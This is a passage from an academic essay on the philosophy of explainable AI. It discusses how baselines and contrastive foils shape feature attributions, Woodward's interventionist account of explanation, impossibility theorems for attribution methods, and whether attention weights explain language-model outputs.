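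In other cases the average hides differences between the answers it combines. Merrick and Taly studied a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and looked at a highly educated person to whom the model gave a surprisingly low score. With everyone in the data as references, education received an attribution of −0.01, so it seemed irrelevant. They then grouped the references into clusters that gave similar attributions. Education received −0.47 against a cluster with 2% of the references, −0.15 against one with 10%, and +0.08 against one with 28%. The average is close to zero because most of the remaining references contributed almost nothing and the positive and negative attributions nearly cancelled out.

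### Choosing the question before the scores

Software usually sets the references by default. Merrick and Taly think the person who wants the explanation should choose them, and they propose a procedure called "formulate, approximate, explain".

To formulate is to ask a contrastive question that picks out the references. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the references should be the essays that did get an A− rather than every essay in the class. To approximate is to sample some of those references, compute the attribution against each one, and estimate the sampling error. Because the final score is an average, the usual formula for the 95% confidence interval of a mean applies:

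$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of references and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s scores across them. To explain is to summarize the results. The mean is enough if most references give similar scores. If they don't, clusters or a few representative comparisons are more informative.

Merrick and Taly applied the procedure to a high-income borrower whom a lending model would have rejected. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for the borrower, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for those it would accept. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 when the borrower was compared with all applications. Their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the comparison was with accepted applications. Someone who saw only the first set of attributions would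 wrongly conclude that these features did not contribute to the rejection.

However, the change was modest. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both lists, with 0.10 and then 0.11, and the borrower's address ranked second in both. A rejected borrower who wanted to know the main reason would have got the same answer from either list.

### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines

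Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, looked for the source of disagreement in simulated data, where they knew the true effect of each feature. Their main example uses the equation

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. $X_3$ is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 2, $X_4$ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Koenen and Wright trained a neural network on 2,000 cases and divided the attribution methods into four groups:

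- Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each feature.
- Methods with a fixed baseline, usually zero, include gradient × input and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another method that works backwards through the layers, use a baseline of the user's choice.
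- Shapley-based methods average over many baselines.

The attribution of the second feature, $X_2$, depends heavily on the baseline. If the network has learned the equation perfectly, the average attribution is 2 with a baseline of zero and 0 with a baseline equal to the feature's mean. The gradient with respect to $X_2$ is 1 in every case.

The baseline can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that $X_2$ is 2 and the other three features are all 1. A perfectly trained network would then give these scores:

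| Feature | Against zero | Against the mean of each feature | Averaged over the whole population | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

$X_2$ ranks first when the baseline is zero and last when it is the mean. Even "the average case" is ambiguous, as the scores for $X_3$ show. The mean of $X_3$ is 0.5, which contributes 0.25 to the output, but the average contribution of $X_3$ over the population is 1. A value of 1 therefore scores 0.75 relative to the contribution of the mean and 0 relative to the average contribution.

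In further simulations with 200 trained networks, Koenen and Wright measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the true effects. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods all did well and largely agreed with one another. Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement between methods comes mainly from their different baselines.

That is good evidence for pluralism, but it covers only part of the problem. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so the scores for $X_2$ against zero and against its mean correlate perfectly, even though they can put the feature at opposite ends of a ranking. The simulations also left out correlated features and interactions between features. When effects are additive, methods with the same baseline give the same scores. The results therefore don't show whether baselines also explain the disagreements that arise when features act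 jointly, and some methods still differ even with the same baseline.

Koenen and Wright are less pluralist about gradients, which they consider unsuitable for measuring how much a feature contributed to a prediction. Yet gradients did very well in another of their tests, where only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. When the effects were linear, gradients separated those 10 from the rest almost perfectly, even with little training data. A pluralist would say that gradients are a good way to find out whether the model responds to a feature, even though they are a bad way to measure how much the feature added.

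### Foils on the output side

So far the output has stayed the same while the baseline changed. In *Contrastive Explanation* (not Hitchcock's work of the same title), the computer scientist Tim Miller changes the foil instead. In his example, an image classifier correctly labels a picture of a crow. A good answer to "why is this a crow?" might cite the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of these don't help answer "why a crow rather than a magpie?", since magpies share all of them except the colour. That answer should cite a difference, such as the magpie's white plumage.

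Some invented numbers show how this works for attributions. Suppose the classifier computes a score for each species, and that against a blank image the features contribute as follows:

| Feature | Crow score | Magpie score | Crow minus magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Feathers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Black belly | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The black belly contributes least to the crow score, but it accounts for the entire difference between the crow and magpie scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both additive across functions, so subtracting the attributions for the magpie score from those for the crow score always gives the correct attributions for the difference. This result agrees with Lipton's Difference Condition, which excludes the beak because the crow's beak has a counterpart in the case for a magpie.

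In practice the foil and the baseline often have to change together. In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika invented a television show that sorts applicants into "no", "maybe" and "yes" by muscle mass, height and gender. Anyone with a muscle mass of 50 or less gets a "no", and anyone above 100 gets a "yes". In between, every man gets a "maybe", but a woman gets one only if her height is above 50 on the show's scale. The decision to explain is the "no" given to a woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height of 47.

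Pliatsika trained a neural network on this data and first ran SHAP with its usual settings, which compare the woman with all applicants. Muscle mass was the most important feature, and gender also ranked high. But her agent wanted to know why she wasn't at least put on the waiting list. To answer that, Pliatsika used only the applicants who got a "maybe" as references, and explained an output that is 1 for "maybe" and 0 for anything else. Muscle mass then contributed nothing, and gender became the main reason.

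Merrick and Taly's decomposition lets us check this against the rules of the show. About 38% of the applicants who got a "maybe" are men with a height above 50, 38% are shorter men, and 24% are women with a height above 50. Gender explains the whole difference in a comparison with a shorter man, height explains all of it in a comparison with a woman, and the two share it equally in a comparison with a taller man. Weighting these comparisons by the size of each group gives attributions of about −0.57 for gender and −0.43 for height. If the agent had asked why she got a "no" rather than a "yes", muscle mass would have received the full −1 and the other two features 0.

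The choice between these questions can matter a lot. Pliatsika points out that the difference in gender's score could affect whether people see the decision as discriminatory.

The example also shows why the baseline and the foil are separate choices. The method builds its hybrid applicants using values from the references, and the output function determines which hybrids count as a success.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used output foils to study mistakes that small open language models made on standard tests. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and an alternative that would have put the answer back on course. They then attributed the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens to the words of the prompt. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare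 without any commas, and the model wrote a comma where "and" would have done. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not counted against the comma, although it did in a larger model from the same family.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much the foil matters, which few studies do. They tried three more contrasts for each of 12 mistakes. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that had contributed most to the mistake stayed in the top ten. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings are stable.

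This much overlap is compatible with pluralism. As long as the wrong token stays the same, its own attributions are part of every comparison, and plausible alternatives at the same point in a sentence are likely to resemble one another. "Why a crow rather than a raven?" and "why a crow rather than a rook?" would also have similar answers. The result is evidence against assuming that every change of foil produces a new explanation, but we can't learn much from only 12 cases about how often the answer would change substantially.

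### Stating the question along with the answer

If attributions answer different questions, the people who receive them need to know which question each one answers. Philosophical pluralism about explanation does not always provide such fine distinctions. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation according to what someone might want to change:

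- Diagnostic explanations identify what in the model led to a particular output.
- Expectation explanations describe how the model behaves in general.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable to a particular person.
- Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting.

Saliency maps (gradient-based heatmaps of an image), LIME and Shapley values are all diagnostic, so the four types can't explain why two of them would disagree. Yao comes closer with the idea that every request for an explanation involves an "effect contrast", and that the relevant causes are those that make a difference to it. Someone who asks why a model classifies images as it does might be interested in the parts of one image, or in how the labels are distributed across one dataset rather than another.

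Pliatsika offers a more precise account for Shapley methods. Each attribution answers a "Shapley question" of how certain features contributed to an outcome relative to the expected outcome for a set of reference cases. To specify the question, we have to state the model, the output to explain, the reference data, the features that share the credit, and how the method fills in the absent ones. Even the choice of features can change the list of scores, as when we treat the two readings of a blood pressure measurement as one feature instead of two.

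Pliatsika wants every attribution to come with a "Shapley Card" that records these choices, along with the purpose of the explanation, the case it concerns and any approximations. For the television show, the two cards would list different references and outputs, so readers would not mistake the two attributions for conflicting answers to the agent's question.

Critics might prefer a single standard method, since long lists of settings are hard to read and make models harder to compare. Pliatsika replies that using a standard method also means answering a standard question, which may not be the one a particular person cares about. That is right, but a card would only tell the agent which question the attribution answers. The agent would still have to work out whether it was the right question. Pliatsika recognizes this and calls for research on how to translate people's questions into settings.

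Another objection is that a complete causal model of the data would determine one correct Shapley attribution, so the disagreement only reflects our ignorance. Pliatsika accepts that causal knowledge would help with filling in absent features. But it would not determine whether we should compare an applicant with the whole population or with some smaller group, or which output we should explain. Even with a complete causal model of the television show, the agent could still ask about either "maybe" or "yes".

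Sarpong and Commey approach the problem from the other direction, with a test for whether two methods really disagree. The steps are:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and the ways they fill in absent features.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a longer and more accurate run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

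KernelSHAP and QII fail at the second step on $f_{both}$ because they draw their references differently. So do SHAP and KernelSHAP on $f_{male}$. By this test, neither pair substantively disagrees. Sarpong and Commey also think that a result's dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers present the result as the only possible one or don't say which baseline they used.

The test is useful in practice, but it depends on how much has to match. In a stricter version, Sarpong and Commey say that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods also share the path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not share this path. If we count every such difference as a difference in the question, no two correctly computed attributions could disagree, because matching all the choices would make them the same calculation.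 Pluralism would then be true by definition. It is a more interesting claim when the question is one a person could ask without knowing the algorithm, such as "why did I get a 'no' rather than a 'maybe'?"

### Errors that the view itself admits

A pluralist can still call an attribution wrong, because once the question is fixed, the calculation has a correct result. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a model of hourly bicycle rentals by comparing it with 100 randomly chosen references. The hour of the day received an attribution of −10, but the confidence interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set as references, it received 3, with an interval of 0.0 to 5.1. Anyone who relied on the smaller sample would have said that the hour lowered the prediction, when on average it slightly raised it.

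The same applies to an experiment in which Pliatsika explained a classifier of handwritten digits with two random sets of 100 reference images. The two runs highlighted noticeably different pixels. Pliatsika gives this as an example of how reference data changes an explanation, but it differs from the television show case. If both sets are meant to represent the same population of images, the two runs are rough estimates of one answer, and where they conflict, at least one is inaccurate.

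A question can also rest on a false presupposition, in which case van Fraassen would say that it does not arise. Suppose someone asks why the television show turned the woman down rather than giving her a "maybe", but compares her with people who got a "yes". Those references didn't get a "maybe" either. On the output that counts only "maybe" as a success, she and all the references score 0, so there is no difference for an attribution to explain. Other questions have impossible foils. If a hiring model returns only 0 or 1, no feature explains why it returned 1 rather than 2. Miller argues that we should answer such a question by saying that the foil could not have happened, rather than by looking for a difference between it and the fact.

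Giving the same feature scores for P and for Q is also an error. Suppose a method gives the beak 3, the feathers 3 and the belly 2 for both the crow score and the magpie score. Subtracting one list from the other leaves zero for every feature, so the scores can't explain why the classifier chose one bird over the other. If each list should sum to the difference between that bird's output and its baseline, and these differences are unequal, at least one list must be miscalculated. A heatmap whose values don't have to sum to that difference could be correctly computed for both birds, but it still wouldn't answer the contrastive question. For instance, both heatmaps might highlight the bird's outline, which would show where the classifier found a bird without explaining why it chose crow over magpie.

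The remaining error is to correctly answer a question that nobody asked. If a doctor wants to know why a model gives a 75-year-old man a high risk of dying within 15 years, comparing him with the general population will probably rank his age as the most important feature. That answer is true, but the doctor already knew that older people are more likely to die. Comparing him with other men of his age could show what is unusual about his health.

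Merrick and Taly found a more extreme case in the income model. When they chose reference values uniformly, as IME does, almost every reference had some capital gains, though more than 90% of the people in the data had none. Capital gains then received an attribution of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the references were real people. The −0.79 is correct for that comparison, but it doesn't help a well-educated person with no capital gains understand why the model gives higher scores to other people who also have none.

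## The interventionist view that an explanation must say what would change the output

Attribution pluralists accept any comparison as a question, provided someone might want the answer. Interventionists also require an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if the things it cites had been different. On this view, a list of scores explains a prediction only if we can use it to work out what would change the prediction.

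Woodward set out the most influential version of the theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He agrees with van Fraassen and Lipton that to explain an outcome is to explain why it occurred rather than some alternative. But van Fraassen let context determine what makes an answer relevant, whereas Woodward counts a factor as relevant if changing it in the right way would change the outcome.

### What counts as an intervention

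Woodward holds that causal claims relate variables, which are properties or quantities that can take more than one value. The reading on a barometer is a variable, and so is whether an applicant is male. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the barometer to show why it matters how X changes. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 20% of days, that the needle drops on exactly those days, and that a storm follows on 50% of them and on 5% of other days. Someone who sees a low needle should then put the chance of a storm at 50%. Someone who pushes the needle down on a day picked at random should put it at 14%, the average for all days, because pushing the needle does nothing to the air. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do"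 for a value that someone has set rather than observed:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) = 0.5$$
$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low})) = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

An intervention on X with respect to Y must meet four conditions, which a drug trial illustrates:

1. The intervention alone determines X. A coin toss decides who takes the drug, and the patients' own doctors have no say.
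2. The intervention has no effect on Y that bypasses X. A trial breaks this condition if patients feel better just because someone gave them a pill.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route. Researchers who give the drug to the healthiest patients break this condition.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those that lie between X and Y. The drug may help patients recover by lowering their fever, but the researchers must not also change their diet.

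The intervention can be one that nobody is able to carry out. The Moon's gravity counts as a cause of the tides, even though no one can alter it, because we can calculate what the tides would do if it were weaker.

The causal effect of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ is the difference that the change makes to Y against a fixed background $B$:

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

When causes interact, the effect of changing one depends on the background. In the hiring model $f_{both}$, which recommends only men who lift well, changing an applicant from a poor lifter to a good one raises the output by 1 for a man but does not change it for a woman. Lifting therefore has no single effect, and any method that gives it one score has to pick a background or average over several.

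### What-if questions, invariance and independent fixability

Woodward thinks an explanation should let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. On his account, a minimal explanation of why Y has the value $y$ consists of a generalization that relates Y to X and a statement of X's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true, and together they must yield $y$. The generalization must also correctly predict a different value of Y for at least one intervention on X.

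Suppose a bank's model computes a credit score as 40 plus 2 points per year of work experience, and an applicant with 5 years gets 50. The equation and the 5 years explain the score, because they also show that an applicant with 10 years would have got 60.

Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it continues to hold under some interventions. "Storms follow a low needle" is not invariant with respect to the needle, because it fails when someone pushes the needle down. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation Invariance Intervention*, distinguishes being invariant from being a law of nature. The bank's equation is not a law, but it might still explain the scores of applicants with less than 20 years of experience, even if it holds only for them. This helps in explaining complicated models, since simple descriptions of them are rarely accurate for all inputs.

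Invariance also distinguishes between models that fit the data equally well, such as the two hiring models that differ only in what would happen if a woman lifted well.

Woodward tests whether X is a direct cause of Y by changing X while holding every other variable fixed. This requires independent fixability, meaning that each variable can be set to any of its values whatever values the others take. A person's age and year of birth don't meet this requirement because, at least within a single year, we can't vary someone's age while keeping their year of birth the same. But if someone enters an age of 30 and a birth year of 1950 into a model, it still returns a number. A model's input fields are therefore usually independently fixable, even when the facts they record about people are not.

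### Whether inputs cause outputs

A bank runs its model as a program on a computer, so what a clerk types into the income field affects the number that appears on the screen. In this sense an applicant's income causes the model's output, even though the model is also a mathematical function and the number 5 does not cause 2 × 5 to equal 10. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) accordingly treats feature values as causes of the prediction.

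These causes are also unusually easy to study. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that an image classifier's prediction is a deterministic function of the pixels, so no hidden common cause can create a misleading correlation between the complete image and the prediction. The classifier gives the same output whether we observe an image or set its pixels by hand, whereas the barometer's reading stops predicting the weather if we push the needle.

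Someone who insists that the dependence is only functional can still apply Woodward's test. Replacing one input and evaluating $f$ again gives the same number whether we call it an intervention or a calculation. Woodward allows that some explanations answer what-if questions without describing interventions, and he calls them non-causal. The causal reading adds a direction. From "score = 40 + 2 × years" we can derive "years = (score − 40) / 2", but changing the displayed score doesn't give the applicant more experience. We already know which numbers are a model's inputs, so we can respect the direction on either reading.

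A more practical ambiguity is whether the intervention changes the input field or the person. White and d'Avila Garcez discuss a Mr Jones, whom a bank's model rejected at an income of $32,000 but would have accepted at $35,000. Suppose the model adds his income in thousands to twice his years in his current job and requires a score of at least 50. With 8 years in the job he scores 48, and changing the income field to 35 raises his score to 51. But if Mr Jones has to change jobs to earn $35,000, his years in the job fall to zero and his score falls to 35. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera pointed out that advice to rejected applicants can fail in this way when changing one feature changes others. The bank can explain the prediction by intervening only on the input fields, but to give reliable advice it would also need a causal model of Mr Jones's life.

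### Running the methods through the test

The methods perform differently on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which is 1 at the input (1,3) and 0 at the baseline (0,0).

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What-if question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | How fast would the output change if this feature changed very slightly? |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | How much would the output fall if this feature were 0 and the other stayed the same? |
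| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | No single one: the score adds up tiny changes at many points between baseline and input |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | No single one: the score averages over changes against different backgrounds |

Occlusion comes closest to Woodward's idea of an intervention. Both of its scores are correct, since setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. It doesn't matter that the scores add up to more than the output, because the effects of separate interventions need not add up to the effect of making them together.

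Occlusion is weak because it tests only one change per feature. The hiring model recommends anyone who is male or a good lifter, and some applicants are both. For such an applicant, replacing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, even though replacing both would change the output to 0. Woodward's theory can handle this case because it allows us to intervene on several variables at once and to hold other variables at values they don't actually have. For example, if we set the applicant's sex to female, lifting ability makes a difference to the output.

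A gradient also measures how the output would change, but only for very small changes to the input, such as adding a little more fertilizer in the model $3x - 2x^2$.

The Shapley value of ½ for $x_2$ is the average of two effects. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 3 changes the output by 0 if $x_1$ is still 0, and by 1 if $x_1$ is already 1. No intervention on $x_2$ in this comparison changes the output by ½. KernelSHAP's attribution of 0.45 for lifting in $f_{both}$ is a similar average. Every replacement behind it changes the output by either 0 or 1, and 45% of them, by weight, change it by 1. (Conditional attributions depart further from the test, because introducing one feature there also changes the likely values of the absent ones.)

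Averaging is legitimate in itself. A drug trial reports an average effect, even though no patient need experience exactly that effect. Every patient in the trial faces the same change, from no drug to drug. KernelSHAP's average for lifting, however, mixes real changes with cases where nothing changes, because half of the references already lift well. An interventionist can accept this average as a summary of many what-if answers, but nobody can recover any particular answer from it.

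### A theorem about reading what-if answers off scores

The integrated gradients score of 0 for $x_2$ could easily mislead someone into thinking that $x_2$ doesn't matter, even though setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that such mistakes can also occur with other functions and methods.

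Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline distribution:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

A feature attribution method is linear in this sense if features that do not interact get the scores they would get on their own. For a model of the form $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, the score of $x_1$ can depend only on $f_1$.

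The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- There is room to vary the feature near its actual value, and part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour the user asks about near the input with a function made of straight pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as that raising an applicant's income slightly would raise the output, or that it would lower it. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the user follows,

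$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves ½ for both, and always accepting the first hypothesis achieves 1 and 0. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The proof constructs models that combine any chosen behaviour near the input with any chosen score. With one feature, completeness alone determines the score, so three invented models are enough to illustrate this. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and each model is linear between the values shown.

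| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C behave identically from 0.5 to 1.5, yet their scores have opposite signs because they differ at the baseline. The construction extends by linearity to models with many features, since we can let the other features contribute nothing.

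So without further assumptions about the model, a positive score does not imply that increasing a feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that changing it would make no difference. Researchers draw such conclusions anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

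The gradients in the table get the direction right, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can always detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes. Han and colleagues had already shown that every method approximates the model badly in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that complete and linear methods can fail in the neighbourhood the user cares about.

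The scores in the table correctly account for the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, so a pluralist can accept the theorem and blame the mistake on the reader. With a single baseline, completeness guarantees that the scores sum to exactly how much the output would fall if every feature took its baseline value. That answers one what-if question, but a rejected applicant can rarely change every feature at once.

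The theorem concerns the worst case, and a user who knows that a model is linear can infer a good deal from its scores. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. One of their examples is the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For $n = 2$, an input of 1, and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. The score and the slope have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

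Experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets tested how the output changed when single features were moved up and down by as much as 10% of their range. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results barely better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These results are stronger evidence against the usual reading than the theorem alone, because the networks were trained in the ordinary way rather than constructed for a proof.

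They suggest testing the model directly. If the output can't change too abruptly, trying enough altered inputs will reveal any effect above a given size. For a watermark of 10 pixels, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for someone who already has a specific question.

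*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved a different kind of limit, which arises when features carry much the same information and equally good models can therefore rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then agree with each model, stay the same across all of them and still put every pair of features in order. If it ranks the same feature first for two models that disagree, it contradicts one of them. The proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. This result concerns models that disagree, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies even to a single model.

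### Whether anyone can intervene on attention

All of these methods change a model's inputs. Researchers have also tried to explain language models using attention weights, which the model computes while producing its output. An attention layer assigns each word a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. A high weight might seem to show that a word was important.

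In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue from Woodward's theory that attention weights can never be a causal explanation. They rely on two experiments from 2019. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that trained models could be given very different attention weights without changing the output. In some cases, even randomly scrambling the weights made no difference to performance. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set weights to zero, and in some cases could remove more than 90% of them without changing the result.

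Both teams inferred that attention weights are a poor guide to why a model gave its output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that some of the tasks were too easy to test this, since models did just as well with all the weights equal. On tasks where attention did help, they objected to changing the weights while freezing the rest of the model, because the layers had been trained together. When they required the altered weights to come from a model trained as a whole, they could change the weights much less without changing the output.

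Grimsley and colleagues take this reply further. The attention layer in these models comes near the end and receives the results of all the earlier layers. They argue that a surgical intervention has to hold everything else constant, which nobody can do in a network of interdependent layers. So neither these experiments nor any others can establish whether attention causes the output. They conclude that where surgical intervention fails, only non-causal explanations are available. These include mathematical explanations, such as the proof that nobody can cross all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, and minimal-model explanations, which show why most of the differences between systems don't matter. Grimsley and colleagues dismiss accounts of attention that merely sound causal as "causal fake news", though such accounts may satisfy their readers.

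This argument requires more of an intervention than Woodward does. His fourth condition allows variables between the cause and the effect to change, and the earlier layers don't have to change. A researcher can run them as usual, overwrite the attention weights and let the later layers compute the output. Overwriting replaces the normal causes of the weights, affects the output only through the weights and leaves the word representations alone, so it seems to meet all four conditions.

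A single attention weight fails the requirement of independent fixability, because the weights must sum to 1. If three words have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, setting the first to 0 means raising the others, for instance to 0.67 and 0.33. But the complete list of weights can still serve as one variable, and the experimenters changed whole lists.

The experiments then have a simpler interpretation. If earlier layers have already spread the relevant information across all the words, so that each representation would lead to an output of 0.9, every weighted average also gives 0.9. Changing the weights would not have changed the output, so the weights don't explain it. They may affect the output on other tasks.

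Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection concerns how relevant such an intervention is, since the trained network might never produce the altered weights itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related complication. When researchers disable an attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel), later parts of a model can partly compensate, so a small effect on the output doesn't prove that the head was doing little. This is a good reason to interpret interventions inside a network carefully, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

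### How much a good explanation covers

Interventions on inputs are easy, and many tools now search for the smallest one that would reverse a decision. The result is a counterfactual instance, such as "if Mr Jones had earned $35,000, the bank would have approved the loan". White and d'Avila Garcez argue that such statements explain little on their own. Mr Jones cannot tell from this one whether his chances improve steadily with income or jump at exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he enrolled on an MBA. They add that physicists would not accept a list of counterfactual cases in place of an equation.

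The CLEAR method is based on the view that an explanation should combine counterfactual instances with an approximately true equation relating the prediction to the features. LIME supplies a local equation but no counterfactual instances. CLEAR supplies both and reports how far the equation's estimates for the counterfactuals differ from the model's actual outputs. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. CLEAR's equation estimated that changing the person's marital status to "married" would raise this to 0.61, but the network's actual output was 0.57, an error of 0.04. KernelSHAP also fits an equation, but its coefficients are Shapley values, so they don't directly give the effect of changing a feature.

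"Explain little" is fair, but "explain nothing" is too strong. Buijsman (2023) observes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that Woodward's minimal definition requires a generalization to be right about only one alternative case. "The bank rejects people like Mr Jones at $32,000 and accepts them at $35,000" arguably meets that requirement, although it is about as shallow as an explanation can be.

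Buijsman uses the theory to grade explanations above that minimum. A better explanation lets someone answer a wider range of what-if questions more accurately. He criticises tools that produce rules such as "the model rejects anyone with an income below $33,000 and no degree", because each rule covers only cases with the same outcome. Someone who wants to understand a rejection also needs to know when the applicant would have been accepted.

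By this standard, a formula that is accurate for incomes from $20,000 to $60,000 is better than one that is equally accurate from $30,000 to $36,000. But range and accuracy can conflict. A straight line fitted to all incomes lets us answer more questions than a curve fitted to a narrow band, but more of the answers may be wrong. Buijsman doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

If we judge an explanation only by how many what-if questions it answers, the best explanation of a model's output is the model itself, since we can answer every such question correctly by running it. Yet a network with a billion parameters is hardly the best explanation of its own predictions. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest matching the explanation to the user, so that a data scientist sees the full equation and a bank customer learns only which features mattered most. This is sensible, but it judges explanations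 by their fit to the user as well as by the number of what-if questions they answer.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) raises the same difficulty for science in general. A high-level explanation, which uses large-scale properties, seems to answer fewer what-if questions than one that uses tiny physical parts. If only the number of answers counted, the lower-level explanation would always be better. Woodward thinks high-level explanations can sometimes be better, so it is important to ask which variables an explanation should use.

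### Different variables, different true answers

Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables. A light switch is a direct cause of the light if the set contains only those two variables, but not if it also contains the current in the wire. Michael Strevens objected that whether one thing causes another at all should not depend on which variables someone has listed. In a 2008 reply, Woodward made his most general notion of cause absolute by saying that X causes Y if it does so relative to at least one suitable set. *Variable relativity of causation is good* argues that he should have kept the relativity.

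Whether part of a model's input makes a difference to its output can depend on the choice of variables. Suppose an X-ray classifier returns "pneumonia" whenever it detects a hospital's stamp, and either half of the stamp is enough. Erasing either half alone leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but erasing the whole stamp changes it. It is therefore true that nothing on the image makes a difference when the halves are separate variables changed one at a time, and also true that the stamp makes a difference when it is a single variable.

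Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that researchers who use different variables will often reach different causal conclusions, but argues that some choices are better than others. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven of Woodward's criteria. Several concern intervention. It should be clear what would happen if someone changed the variable, the change should have unambiguous effects, and it should be possible to change the variable independently of the others. Woodward also favours variables whose relationships are as close to deterministic as possible and stay stable when background conditions change.

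*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, a standard example of a bad variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, some associated with a higher risk of heart disease and some with a lower one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a unit of one kind adds 2 points of risk and a unit of another removes 1, raising total cholesterol by 10 units could add 20 points or remove 10. The question "What if total cholesterol were 10 units higher?" therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies how much each kind changes.

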